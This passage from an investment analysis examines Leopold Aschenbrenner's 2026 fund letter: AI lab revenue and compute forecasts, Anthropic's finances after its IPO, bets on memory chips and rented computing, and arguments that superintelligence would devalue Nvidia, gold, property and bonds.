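The slowest pace is uncertain because it is measured over only a few months. If the $81 billion dates from the start of October, the doubling time was about 6.3 months and the result would be about $420 billion. The slowdown may also have been temporary. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192*, at the end of October, that Anthropic's growth had picked up again after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. A chip shortage may also have limited sales, since Aschenbrenner estimates that SpaceX raised the price of the computing power it rents to Anthropic by about 60% in October.

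Still, the slowdown counts against the idea that revenue closely follows technical progress. Aschenbrenner thinks AI was improving faster than ever in the autumn of 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than in the spring and OpenAI's stopped growing. In his base case, OpenAI's revenue grows four- to eightfold by the end of 2027, so it would have to double every four to six months after two months without growth.

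Doubling revenue gets harder as a company grows. Anthropic's last doubling on the way to $950 billion a year would add about $475 billion in annualized sales in under four months, almost six times its total annualized sales in October.

The investors' range of $120 billion to $200 billion looks low compared with the table. Even the slowest pace there would take Anthropic to $230 billion, so investors who believe the range expect growth to slow further. The range is Aschenbrenner's own summary of what others think, and he gains as an investor if they prove too cautious. But bank and broker analysts seem to expect something similar. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's market value is about 9.3 times these analysts' forecast of its 2027 revenue. If that refers to the $1.28 trillion the company was worth on its first day of trading, the forecast is about $138 billion.

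Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay was also too optimistic about revenue. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) calls this the essay's clearest miss, but adds that an error of less than a factor of two is not so bad. When revenue grows this fast, such an error is mostly about timing. If the labs' revenue is only $500 billion a year at the end of 2027 and doubles every four and a half months, it will reach $1 trillion a year in mid-May 2028.

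### The computing power behind $1 trillion

Aschenbrenner also compares how much revenue different businesses earn per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and readers can use his figures to check whether the labs will have enough chips. 虎嗅网 gives the figures as $0.15 for Bitcoin, $1.30 for OpenAI, $2.70 for Anthropic and $11 for computing that only serves outside customers. The labs average far less than $11 because they also use their chips for training, research and their own staff.

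One gigawatt of capacity running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At $10 of revenue per kilowatt-hour, that brings in about $88 billion, so $1 trillion a year requires about 11 gigawatts, or about 57 gigawatts at $2 per kilowatt-hour.

The labs now earn about $2 per kilowatt-hour on average. Dividing each lab's run-rate by its revenue per kilowatt-hour gives about 3.4 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic and 4.4 for OpenAI. The total of 7.8 gigawatts is close to the 7.5 on the letter's capacity chart for 2026, which suggests the chart covers these two labs. The more capacity they add by the end of 2027, the less they have to earn per kilowatt-hour to reach $1 trillion a year.

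| Capacity running at the end of 2027 | Revenue needed per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 7.5 gigawatts (no growth) | $15.20 |
| 15 gigawatts (twofold growth) | $7.60 |
| 29 gigawatts (same growth as from 2024 to 2026) | $3.90 |
| 57 gigawatts (nearly eightfold growth) | $2.00 |

Without new capacity, even if the labs stopped all training, they could not reach $1 trillion a year unless they charged customers more per kilowatt-hour than they do now. With 29 gigawatts, they could reach it by using about 36% of their capacity for outside customers at $11 per kilowatt-hour, leaving the rest for their own use. Anthropic's average of $2.70 suggests that it uses about a quarter of its capacity for customers today. Research would get a smaller share of the chips but about three times as many as now. Aschenbrenner's forecasts of revenue and technical progress are therefore compatible if capacity keeps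 growing nearly fourfold a year.

虎嗅网 objects that the price of inference falls every quarter, but newer chips and better algorithms also get more work out of each kilowatt-hour. If the price of an answer halves and the same electricity produces twice as many answers, revenue per kilowatt-hour stays the same. That revenue falls only if prices drop faster than efficiency improves, which depends largely on how hard the labs compete.

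The long wait for power equipment is a harder problem, because it means the labs must already have ordered most of what will run at the end of 2027. Anthropic has certainly ordered a lot. Its prospectus lists $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments, according to *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026). Mowshowitz mentions a new $63 billion debt deal for TPUs, Google's AI chips. 凤凰网 gives a total of about $900 billion in computing commitments, which presumably includes less binding agreements.

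One of Anthropic's leases gives a rough idea of how much capacity these sums would buy. SpaceX rents Anthropic about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to 虎嗅网. If each chip draws about one kilowatt, as Aschenbrenner assumes for Nvidia's H100, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for about a third of a gigawatt. At that price, $265.6 billion would rent nearly 6 gigawatts for a year, and $900 billion would rent nearly 20.

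Anthropic would need 18 to 23 gigawatts to reach his base case at $3.90 of revenue per kilowatt-hour. Long contracts usually cost less per chip than this lease, but the payments probably cover several years. The commitments so far look too small for the base case, unless Anthropic signs much more during 2027 or earns much more per kilowatt-hour.

### How quickly companies adopt AI

The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast is the growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers. 虎嗅网, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, so a group that spent $1 million then spends about $9 million now. If spending by Anthropic's October customers also grew ninefold over the following year, its run-rate would reach about $730 billion by October 2027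 without any new customers, which is within Aschenbrenner's base case.

Another ninefold increase would be unusual. A software company that spent $100,000 on AI last year can spend $900,000 this year without much trouble. To multiply its spending by nine again, it would have to find $8.1 million, and at some point AI competes with salaries for the same budget. The earliest customers are also likely to be the keenest, and many of them write software, where AI is already most useful.

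Cloud partners can speed up adoption. A company that already has a contract with Amazon or Google can add Claude to it without approving a new supplier, which often takes large organisations months. But the company still has to redesign its work around the model. An insurer could give every employee Claude in a week and still take a year to decide which claims to settle without a person involved.

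There is less evidence that customers already profit from their spending on AI. In October 2026 Linford's newsletter reported that an economist at the investment firm Apollo had found no gains in profit margins from AI outside the big technology companies. AI may still be useful to other businesses, which may be paying for it before the benefits arrive or passing the savings on to their own customers through lower prices. But for the $1 trillion forecast to come true, these businesses would have to raise their spending many times over within about a year, most of them before their accounts show that the money already spent was worth it.

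## Why he favours Anthropic, memory chips and computing power over Nvidia

If superintelligence arrives in 2028, many companies have only a few years of profits left, so an investor has to consider how soon an asset will earn back its price. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner prefers assets that repay their cost before AI makes them obsolete, or assets that no technology can copy. He avoids companies whose value lies in the knowledge of their engineers and managers, because he expects AI to acquire it too.

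Investors who pay 25 times a company's yearly profit for its shares expect that profit to continue for decades. If AI ends it after five years, they get back a fifth of their money. Shares that cost twice the yearly profit earn back their price in two years, so later profits matter much less. The rule therefore favours companies that earn a lot now because they sell something scarce, even if their long-term prospects are poor.

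### What the fund owns

About 70% of the fund's money is in public shares and 30% in private companies, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). The proportions were reversed in August, before Anthropic, then the largest private holding, listed on the stock exchange.

Large funds must publish their American-listed holdings every quarter. The fund's filing for 30 September lists $1.58 billion of holdings, and three positions make up nearly three-quarters of that. They are $440.7 million of shares in Sharon AI, which runs AI chips for other companies, and call options on $389.2 million of Bloom Energy shares and $332.6 million of Nebius shares. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It can gain many times what it cost if the share rises well above that price, but it expires worthless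 if the share stays below it.

Dina reports that the fund has stopped borrowing, but options also magnify gains and losses. Unlike with borrowing, the fund can't lose more than it paid for them. The filing leaves out Anthropic, which was still private, and shares listed only in Seoul or Tokyo, so it covers just a small part of the portfolio.

### Anthropic

The fund first invested in Anthropic in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion. At the offering price in November 2026, the investment had gained about 14.8 times, according to 晓静. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, 2026), 25 times the earlier valuation. The fund's gain was smaller, probably because Anthropic issued many new shares in between, which reduced the part of the company each old share represented. Any shares the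 fund bought later at higher prices would also lower its average gain.

Aschenbrenner still thinks the shares are cheap. He writes that even if he were starting again at the offering price, Anthropic would be the fund's "largest position by some margin", though he may sell some of it as he would any other stock. BigGo Finance reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day but had fallen to $73.85 at one point on 25 November, 11% below the offering price.

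Aschenbrenner's wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and according to Varun she is the only person who reports directly to Amodei. Aschenbrenner therefore has family as well as financial reasons to want the company to succeed. Readers can check many of his figures in Anthropic's filings, but these ties are a reason to be careful with his judgment of the company's future.

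Aschenbrenner's case for Anthropic starts with its margins. He puts the inference margin at about 86%, and the margin after the computing cost of training at 42%. Of every $100 customers pay, about $14 goes on running the models and $44 on training new ones, which leaves $42 to cover salaries and other costs. The 42% margin is the better guide to the business, because a lab that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model. It is still high for a company growing this fast, and he adds that Anthropic already generates more cash than it spends.

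Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, broadly agrees after an independent reading of the company's prospectus. Williams reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose to $11.6 billion from $4.7 billion in the first, but mainly questions why revenue did not grow faster in the third quarter.

Aschenbrenner compares the labs to makers of jet engines. Airlines buy similar aircraft, fly the same routes and compete on fares, so they struggle to keep much profit. Very few companies can build the engines. The airlines in his comparison are companies that build products on a lab's model, such as a contract-review service that uses Claude. He expects competition to wear away their profits while the labs keep their prices up. Old models get cheap, but he thinks customers will pay for each new one because it can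 do work its predecessor couldn't. Labs are less protected than engine makers in one way, because a software company can often switch models quite quickly, while an airline can't swap a plane's engines overnight.

### Is Anthropic cheap?

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's market value is about 9.3 times analysts' forecast of its 2027 revenue, but less than twice Aschenbrenner's forecast. The two ratios probably use different measures of revenue. A ratio below 2 requires revenue of more than $750 billion if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, or more than $640 billion if it is worth $1.28 trillion, as some reports say. Aschenbrenner's base case of $600 billion to $780 billion is a run-rate for the end of 2027, when sales would be at their highest.

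Sales over the whole year would be much lower. If Anthropic's revenue grew steadily from its October 2026 level to his base case, it would total roughly $290 billion to $345 billion in 2027, and the company's market value would be about four to five times that. If Aschenbrenner is right, the shares are about half as expensive as analysts think. That is a good reason to buy, but a much weaker one than a drop from 9.3 to 2 would be.

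According to 凤凰网, Aschenbrenner is not worried by Anthropic's computing commitments of about $900 billion, 11 times its October run-rate. Whether he should be depends on when the payments fall due and how many Anthropic could cancel. Computing now takes about 58% of Anthropic's revenue. If the payments were spread evenly over five years, Anthropic would pay $180 billion a year and need about $310 billion in annual revenue to keep its present margin. Over ten years, it would need about $155 billion a year.

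In Aschenbrenner's base case, Anthropic's run-rate passes $310 billion during 2027, and the company would probably have been better off ordering more. If its run-rate instead levelled off at $200 billion, the top of the range he says investors expect, the five-year schedule would take 90% of its revenue. Williams similarly concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its promised spending. The commitments therefore make the company much more sensitive to a delay than its margins suggest.

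Anthropic's cash gives it some protection. Aschenbrenner put it at over $200 billion, which FourWeekMBA listed as an error because it exceeds the September total in the company's filing. But that total predates the closing of Anthropic's share sale, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, four days before the date of the letter. The company received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and about $26.0 billion from a private sale at the same price, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

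| Anthropic's cash | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 | 131.9 |
| Its proceeds from the public offering | 91.6 |
| Proceeds from the private sale | 26.0 |
| Total, before expenses and other changes since September | 249.5 |

The share sale more than explains the gap. Aschenbrenner's figure would have been too high on the letter's date only if Anthropic had used up nearly $50 billion in eight weeks. His figure was probably correct, and the filing was older.

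### Memory chips

Aschenbrenner is betting on memory because agents need a lot of it. As a language model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The store grows with the length of the task. If a model keeps 100 kilobytes for each piece of text, a million pieces take up 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, an Nvidia chip that many data centres use. An agent that has worked for three days on a large program needs far more memory than a chatbot answering a short question, and a company may run hundreds of agents at once.

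Memory must be fast as well as large, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed right next to the processor. DRAM is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash, which is used for storage in phones and memory cards, is slower and cheaper and keeps its contents. Aschenbrenner expects the DRAM shortage to make AI companies move more of their data to NAND. For example, an AI agent waiting for a person's approval could keep its notes in flash until it resumes work.

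SK Hynix of South Korea makes DRAM and high-bandwidth memory, while Kioxia of Japan and SanDisk of the United States make NAND. Aschenbrenner calls SK Hynix one of the fund's most successful investments. According to 晓静, the fund first bought the shares at about 180,000 won ($123), when the company was worth about $100 billion, and they later rose about 16-fold to 2.92 million won ($1,990). They have since lost nearly two-thirds of that gain, leaving them at about six times the fund's first price. 凤凰网 reports that Kioxia has fallen about 80%, and that SanDisk rose from $11 to $292 before dropping below $80. These falls contributed to the fund's losses in July.

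Aschenbrenner still likes the shares because he estimates they cost only one to two times next year's earnings. At that price, a company could buy back all its shares with one or two years of profit. He writes that either the price will go up or the fund will be among the last outside shareholders. He is right if profits stay at next year's level, because each buyback divides those profits among fewer shares.

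Memory shares often look cheap at the top of a boom, though, because investors expect it to end. When prices are high, every manufacturer builds new factories, and when those open, prices collapse. An investor who pays twice next year's earnings would just recover the price even if profits halved every year after that, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. But memory makers usually spend a large part of their profits on new factories instead of paying it to shareholders. Aschenbrenner's calculation works only if the companies limit this spending or demand from agents grows faster than the new supply.

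### The price of computing power

The fund's third large bet is on computing power for rent. It includes Nebius, Sharon AI and Fluidstack, which runs groups of AI chips for customers. Bloom Energy is part of the same bet because its fuel cells can power a data centre on site, without the long wait for a grid connection. Aschenbrenner estimates that the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN have market values of only 1 to 1.2 times the capacity they have running or under contract.

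Aschenbrenner forecasts that in 2029 short-term computing will rent for $26 for each kilowatt-hour of electricity the chips use, compared with a market expectation of $1.66. He puts an H100's power draw at one kilowatt, so his forecast amounts to $26 an hour for one chip. If cooling and other equipment raise the draw to 1.3 kilowatts, his forecast is $33.80 an hour and the market expectation is $2.16.

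His forecast of $26 an hour is more than eight times the present rent. An H100 cost $3.10 an hour on 25 November, according to a figure 凤凰网 cites from Ornn Data, which tracks chip rents. The forecast is also twelve times the $2.16 an hour that traders on the prediction market Polymarket expected for December 2028. The Polymarket figure matches the letter's market expectation at 1.3 kilowatts, although that may be a coincidence.

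Aschenbrenner writes that short-term rents for an H100 have already risen from between $1 and $2 an hour to more than $5. That figure is well above the Ornn price but close to what some large customers pay. Anthropic's lease from SpaceX works out at $5.27 per chip per hour, though some of those chips may be newer than the H100.

Contract length explains much of the variation. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists what customers pay each year for a megawatt of capacity. The table converts these figures to dollars per kilowatt-hour, assuming the chips draw full power all year, and adds the two forecasts for 2029.

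| Contract or forecast | Million dollars per megawatt per year | Dollars per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about 40 | 4.57 |
| SpaceX with Anthropic and Google, 90 days' notice after an initial period (HSBC estimate) | 22 to 50 | 2.51 to 5.71 |
| IREN, three years | over 20 | over 2.28 |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | 18.2 to 18.7 | 2.08 to 2.13 |
| Nscale, five years (average) | 13.45 | 1.54 |
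| IREN with Microsoft, five years | 9.7 | 1.11 |
| Market expectation for 2029 | 14.5 | 1.66 |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2029 | 228 | 26.00 |

The price the market expects for 2029 is thus close to what customers already pay under five-year contracts. Customers who need chips this month pay two to four times as much. If computing gets scarcer, companies with uncommitted chips to rent at the new price will gain most. IREN can't charge Microsoft $26 for capacity it has already promised for five years at $1.11, so the fund's bet depends on how much capacity the companies it invests in have left to sell.

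At Aschenbrenner's price of $26 per kilowatt-hour, new capacity would pay for itself in about 80 days, before electricity and other running costs. On the same basis, it would take 15 months under CoreWeave's short contracts and just over five years under the Microsoft contract. These estimates use a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt of AI infrastructure, or $50 million per megawatt, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in Berlin on 21 October.

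Aschenbrenner bases his high price on the value of the work a chip can do. He considers an H100 roughly equal to a human brain in computing power. According to 晓静, he estimates that computing used to bring in $1 to $2 per kilowatt-hour and brings in $5 to $10 when AI does the work of a virtual intern. He thinks that figure could reach hundreds of dollars if AI could do the work of a highly skilled professional, and he expects rents to rise too.

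The value of a chip's work sets only an upper limit on its rent, because chip owners compete with each other. If a chip does $100 of legal work an hour and costs $2 an hour to own and run, its owner would rather rent it out for $20 than leave it idle, and another owner would accept $15. Rents stay near the value of the work only while customers want more chips than exist. 晓静 similarly argues that the forecast requires supply not to grow faster than demand. At a payback time of 80 days, every builder would want to add capacity, so shortages of chips and power equipment would have to hold supply back. Aschenbrenner expects AI and robots to begin easing those shortages from 2028, which would make a very high rent in 2029 harder to sustain.

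High rents would also hurt Anthropic, which rents much of its computing. By Aschenbrenner's figures, labs earn about $11 per kilowatt-hour from capacity that serves outside customers, and at an 86% margin the computing costs them about $1.54. A lab that paid $26 per kilowatt-hour would lose money on every answer at current revenue. To keep its margin, it would have to earn about $186, nearly 17 times as much as now. The fund's bets on Anthropic and computing power can both succeed if AI's work becomes that much more valuable, or if Anthropic has secured enough capacity at fixed prices before rents rise. Otherwise, part of a large gain on computing would come out of Anthropic's profits.

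An H100 will also be old by 2029. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an H100 could rent for well under $26 an hour even if the forecast is right for computing in general. For the same reason, the Polymarket price for an old chip doesn't directly contradict a higher price per kilowatt-hour for new ones. But it is evidence that traders don't expect as severe a shortage as Aschenbrenner does, since a severe shortage would make even old chips expensive.

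### The Sharon AI contract

In the letter, Aschenbrenner presents the most that Nvidia might pay Sharon AI, about $4.9 billion, as a guaranteed minimum. This error matters more than the supposed mistake about Anthropic's cash because it concerns the largest position in the fund's September filing.

If Sharon AI delivered half the machines and ran them for the full term, it would presumably receive about half the money. A real guarantee would make Nvidia bear the risk of delays and breakdowns, but under the contract as Sharon AI describes it, Sharon AI and its shareholders bear much of that risk. Aschenbrenner had so much money in those shares that he had good reason not to mistake the contract for a guarantee.

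The contract also ties the fund to Nvidia, a company he expects to fail in its present form. IREN has a five-year contract with Nvidia too. These bets can pay off even if Nvidia eventually loses its dominance of the market, as long as it keeps paying its bills for several years.

### Nvidia

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Most of its value therefore lies in its engineers' knowledge, its designs and its CUDA software. Aschenbrenner expects AI to copy these assets, and thinks Nvidia will last only a few years in its present form.

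Chip designers describe a chip in code, simulate it, correct the errors and arrange billions of transistors on a piece of silicon. A computer can check much of this work, just as it can test a program, so AI may learn to do it fairly quickly. A lab with thousands of automated chip engineers could design a processor for its own models and pay TSMC to make it, so the lab would no longer have to pay Nvidia's profit margin.

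Customers stay on CUDA because leaving means rewriting their code, and AI could also do that work. An agent could translate code for another company's chip, run both versions and compare the results. If the new version were wrong or slow, the agent would revise it and try again. A move that now takes a team of specialists a year might take a few days, and Nvidia would then have to compete much more on price.

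Some of Nvidia's largest potential customers already have alternatives. Williams lists Amazon, Google, SpaceX's AI business and Broadcom among the companies that Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power from. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and Broadcom helps other companies design theirs. CUDA therefore no longer completely prevents a lab with excellent engineers from using other chips, and if AI can do the same engineering cheaply, it will become easier for everyone else to switch too.

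The change will take time even if Aschenbrenner is right about AI. A finished design takes months to manufacture, and TSMC's most advanced factories have limited capacity. The new chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which he himself says is scarce. If an AI finished a better design in early 2028, large numbers of the chips might not reach data centres until 2029 or later. In the meantime, Nvidia could use the same AI to improve its own designs, and it has long experience of what goes wrong in practice. It seems reasonable to guess that Nvidia has a few more years if superhuman chip engineers arrive on his schedule, and any delay would extend that time by at least as long.

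Huang's remarks in October, a month before the letter, amount to a defence of Nvidia. He put revenue at $40 billion a year for a gigawatt that costs $50 billion to build. At that rate a customer recovers the cost in 15 months and has little reason to wait for a cheaper chip. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the $40 billion figure matches only contracts of three to six months, and that five-year contracts pay between a quarter and just under half of that. A builder who needs five years to recover the cost has to worry about competition from a better chip in the third year, so Huang's argument holds only while short-term rents stay high.

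Aschenbrenner had bet against chip companies before. According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), the fund opened put options, which gain value when a share falls, in the first quarter of 2026. They covered $8.46 billion of shares in nearly every major AI chip company, though the options themselves would have cost much less. The fund may have bought them partly as insurance for its other AI holdings, so they don't show that he already expected Nvidia to collapse. He has since suspended short selling, and Dina reports that he expects to resume it one day.

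### The other companies

Aschenbrenner applies the same reasoning to about 400 companies in the S&P 500. He argues that most of their market value comes from expertise, brands, technical barriers and good organisation, and much less from buildings and machines. He expects superintelligence to shorten the life of a company from decades to years. The shorter life alone could remove most of the value of a company priced at 25 times its yearly profit, even if profits held up well until the end.

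He names several other chip companies, including Broadcom, AMD, Qualcomm and Arm, as well as Synopsys, which sells software to chip designers. He also expects ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, to weaken as AI finds new ways of making chips. His list includes Tesla and SpaceX, which Musk runs.

He thinks people will no longer need Microsoft's Windows and Office when agents do the work directly. An agent that prepares a budget, for example, doesn't need Excel's menus. He also expects new ways of using AI to replace Apple's devices and app store, and faster drug discovery to make Eli Lilly's patents less valuable.

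The threat is closer for some of these companies than for others. An AI can write a spreadsheet program in days, and customers can start using it the same day. A patent stops rivals from selling the same drug, so even with AI they would have to find a different drug for the same disease and test it on patients for years. A competitor to ASML would have to build extremely precise machines and persuade chipmakers to trust them. So Lilly and ASML would probably keep their profits well after AI had matched their scientists. Some companies would also gain from using AI as a cheaper source of expertise, at least until competitors used the same AI to cut prices. 凤凰网 reports a related objection, that if AI destroys advantages this easily, rivals could also catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

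TSMC is an intermediate case. Aschenbrenner expects it to earn enormous profits for several years, because every new AI chip has to be made in a factory and few companies can make the most advanced chips. He thinks AI and robots will later build better factories and end this advantage. He therefore expects TSMC to decline later than Nvidia, and this prediction depends on his forecasts for robots as well as for software. By his rule, an investor could reasonably own TSMC for a few years, provided its profits repay the price of the shares in that time.

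Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to create $500 trillion of wealth and destroy the same amount, so investors' returns depend on who owns the new wealth. If Anthropic captured 3% of it, the company would be worth $15 trillion, ten times its value at the offering price. This helps explain why he wants to keep a large holding after a gain of nearly 15 times.

He expects $500 trillion to disappear, but the whole S&P 500 was worth only about $60 trillion at the end of 2025. Even if all 500 companies became worthless, most of the loss would have to come from other assets, such as foreign companies, bonds and property.

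## Gold, property, bonds and the Mona Lisa as long-term assets

Property would have to account for much of the $500 trillion loss that Aschenbrenner expects. SIFMA, a trade association for the American securities industry, valued the world's shares at about $127 trillion and its bonds at about $145 trillion in 2024. All the gold ever mined would be worth about $28 trillion at $4,000 an ounce. If all three became worthless, the loss would be about $300 trillion. Most of the other $200 trillion would have to come from property, which the estate agent Savills valued at about $390 trillion at the start of 2025. Property would therefore have to lose about half its value, or somewhat less given that share prices have risen since 2024.

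### Can robots make another one?

Aschenbrenner judges a long-term asset by whether superintelligence and robots could make more of it, or make a better substitute. This follows from ordinary economics. If a warehouse sells for $10 million and an equally good one next door costs $6 million to build, developers will keep building until the gap closes. If robots cut the building cost to $1 million, the old warehouse also loses most of its value, even if it is as good as before.

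He applies the same idea to companies. According to 虎嗅网, the letter values American non-financial companies at about $77 trillion, including $28 trillion of physical assets and $5 trillion of intellectual property recorded in company accounts. The other $44 trillion is not on balance sheets and consists mainly of employees' knowledge and unrecorded intellectual property. This knowledge is under threat, and cheap robots would extend the threat to the physical assets.

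### Gold

Landymore quotes the letter in English in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (2026). Aschenbrenner imagines an investor who has lost money on bonds and moves what remains into gold. He writes that "gold will become ample, and prices will collapse" if AI makes it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s, a condition the headline omits.

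It would take a lot of metal to make the price of gold collapse. Gold doesn't corrode and people rarely throw it away, so nearly all the gold ever mined still exists. The World Gold Council, an industry body, estimates the total at about 220,000 tonnes, and mines add only about 3,700 tonnes a year, or 1.7%.

The next table assumes that people always want to hold the same total value of gold, so doubling the amount of gold halves its price. Real buyers might behave differently, but the assumption gives a sense of scale.

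| New gold (tonnes) | Years of present mine output | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 24,000 | 6.5 | 10% |
| 220,000 | 59 | 50% |
| 1,980,000 | 535 | 90% |

If asteroid miners produced as much gold as all the mines on Earth, the price after ten years would be only about 13% lower than without them. A 90% fall would require nearly two million tonnes of asteroid gold. At one gram of gold per tonne, a common grade for large open-pit mines, the miners would have to process about two trillion tonnes of rock.

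Asteroids may not be the best source of gold, and few people outside the letter expect large-scale asteroid mining by the early 2030s. Colliander (2026), in *Asteroider värda biljoner?*, reports the International Copper Study Group's finding that most metals are more concentrated in ores on Earth. Robots that could mine an asteroid could also dig deeper mines on Earth and work deposits now too poor to mine profitably. Aschenbrenner's conclusion about gold could therefore come true without space travel, though probably more slowly.

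The price could fall long before the new metal arrived. Gold pays no interest, so people who buy it as an investment depend on selling it later at a good price. If they expected $400 an ounce in 2033, few would pay $4,000 in 2029. Even a 20% chance of a 90% fall lowers the expected price by 18%, and investors who dislike risk would pay less still.

The first extra supply would come from investors and central banks. They hold about 40% of all gold, nearly 90,000 tonnes, which equals 24 years of mine output. They could sell much of it within months if they stopped trusting it to keep its value. Gold would not become worthless, because jewellers and electronics makers would buy more as it got cheaper.

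This also makes asteroid mining risky. Brown (2026) argues in *Asteroid mining gets sold as a trillion-dollar gold rush* that bringing platinum back to Earth would crash its price. Miners produce less than 200 tonnes of platinum a year, so a single large shipment could swamp the market. The gold market could absorb far more, but a company that needed a high gold price to pay for its spacecraft would still be in trouble if its launch announcement made investors sell gold.

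### Property

The Chinese financial news site 金融界 gives the fullest account of the property argument in *黄金房产不再避险？* (2026). Aschenbrenner thinks big-city property is expensive because cities have workers and infrastructure, and because good buildings cost a lot to put up. Robot workers would let industry move to thinly populated areas, including deserts and sites at sea, and robot building crews would make large buildings much cheaper to construct and renovate.

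The second point is about buildings, but people who buy a house also buy the land under it. Davis and Heathcote (2007), in *The Price and Quantity of Residential Land in the United States*, found that land made up a little over a third of the value of American homes. Davis and Palumbo (2008), in *The Price of Residential Land in Large US Cities*, estimated that the average share in 46 metropolitan areas rose from about a third in 1984 to about half in 2004. In the most expensive cities, the share can reach 80%.

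The table shows how much of each $100 of a home's value would remain if robots cut building costs by 80%, for three possible changes in land prices.

| Land's share of the home's value | Land price halves | Land price stays the same | Land price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $31 | $48 | $83 |
| 50% | $35 | $60 | $110 |
| 80% | $44 | $84 | $164 |

Cheaper construction can raise the price of land. Suppose a flat in a popular district sells for $1 million and costs $400,000 to build, which leaves $600,000 for the land. Robots then cut the building cost to $80,000, but planning rules prevent anyone from adding more flats. Buyers still compete for the same number of homes and still pay $1 million, so existing flats keep their value and a developer can offer $920,000 for the land.

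Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest where the rules allow more building, because developers there will add flats until the price falls. Glaeser and Gyourko (2018), in *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply*, found that homes in much of the United States sell for about what they cost to build, or less, while prices in places such as San Francisco are far higher than building costs. Robots would probably lower house prices more where homes already sell for close to building cost or less. In San Francisco, a home's value would depend more on the city's planning politics than on its builders.

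The history of house prices also suggests that land matters more than buildings. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017), which covers 14 rich countries since 1870, attributes about 80% of the rise in house prices after the Second World War to rising land prices. Even very cheap construction would not remove the main cause of that rise.

Aschenbrenner's first point, that industry could leave the cities, is therefore the more important one, because it could lower the price of land. The pandemic provides some evidence. *Flattening the Curve* (Gupta, Mittal, Peeters and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2022) found that American house prices and rents rose faster in the suburbs than in city centres once many people could work from home. If robots did most of the work, even fewer people would need to live near an office.

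But people also choose a place for its beaches, schools, restaurants and neighbours, and may care more about these things if they no longer have to work. Robots could build a copy of a Venetian palace, but they couldn't reproduce its location on the Grand Canal. By Aschenbrenner's own test, land in such places should hold its value nearly as well as a famous painting. His prediction seems plausible for ordinary offices, warehouses and suburban houses, but weak for the most sought-after land. For the world's property to lose half its total value, land prices would also have to fall sharply.

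### Bonds

The argument against bonds is about interest rates, not copying. A bond promises fixed payments, and those payments are worth less when investors can earn more elsewhere. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

Faster growth raises real interest rates for two reasons. People who expect to be much richer in a few years want to spend some of that money now, so they save less and borrow more. Companies also want to borrow more to invest when they expect high profits from new data centres or robot factories, so lenders can charge higher rates.

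Economists often summarise the first effect in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and consumption grows 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If consumption growth rises to 10%, the real rate rises to 11%.

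A ten-year bond that costs $1,000, pays $40 a year and returns the $1,000 at the end has a yield of 4%, which is the buyer's annual return at that price. If new bonds start to pay 9%, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one. A buyer would value its ten payments of $40 at $257 and the final $1,000 at $422, since $422 invested at 9% grows to $1,000 in ten years. The price falls to $679, a loss of 32%.

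| Yield on new bonds | Price of the ten-year bond | Price of a 30-year bond with the same payments |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 6% | $853 | $725 |
| 9% | $679 | $486 |
| 14% | $478 | $300 |

Aschenbrenner exaggerates when he writes of a "long-duration" portfolio "wiped out", though less so for 30-year bonds than for ten-year ones. An investor with three-month government bills would lose almost nothing and could soon reinvest at the higher rate. Inflation-linked bonds would not help, because they compensate for rising prices, not for a higher real rate.

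Higher real rates would hurt gold too, possibly years before any asteroid mine opened, because people who hold gold give up the interest they could earn elsewhere. Land has better protection because rents can grow. A simple formula values land at its yearly rent divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate of rents. Land that earns $30,000 a year is worth $1 million if the interest rate is 5% and rents grow 2% a year. If the interest rate rises to 11% and rent growth to 8%, the land is still worth $1 million. If the interest rate rises to 11% but rents still grow only 2%, its value drops to about $333,000.

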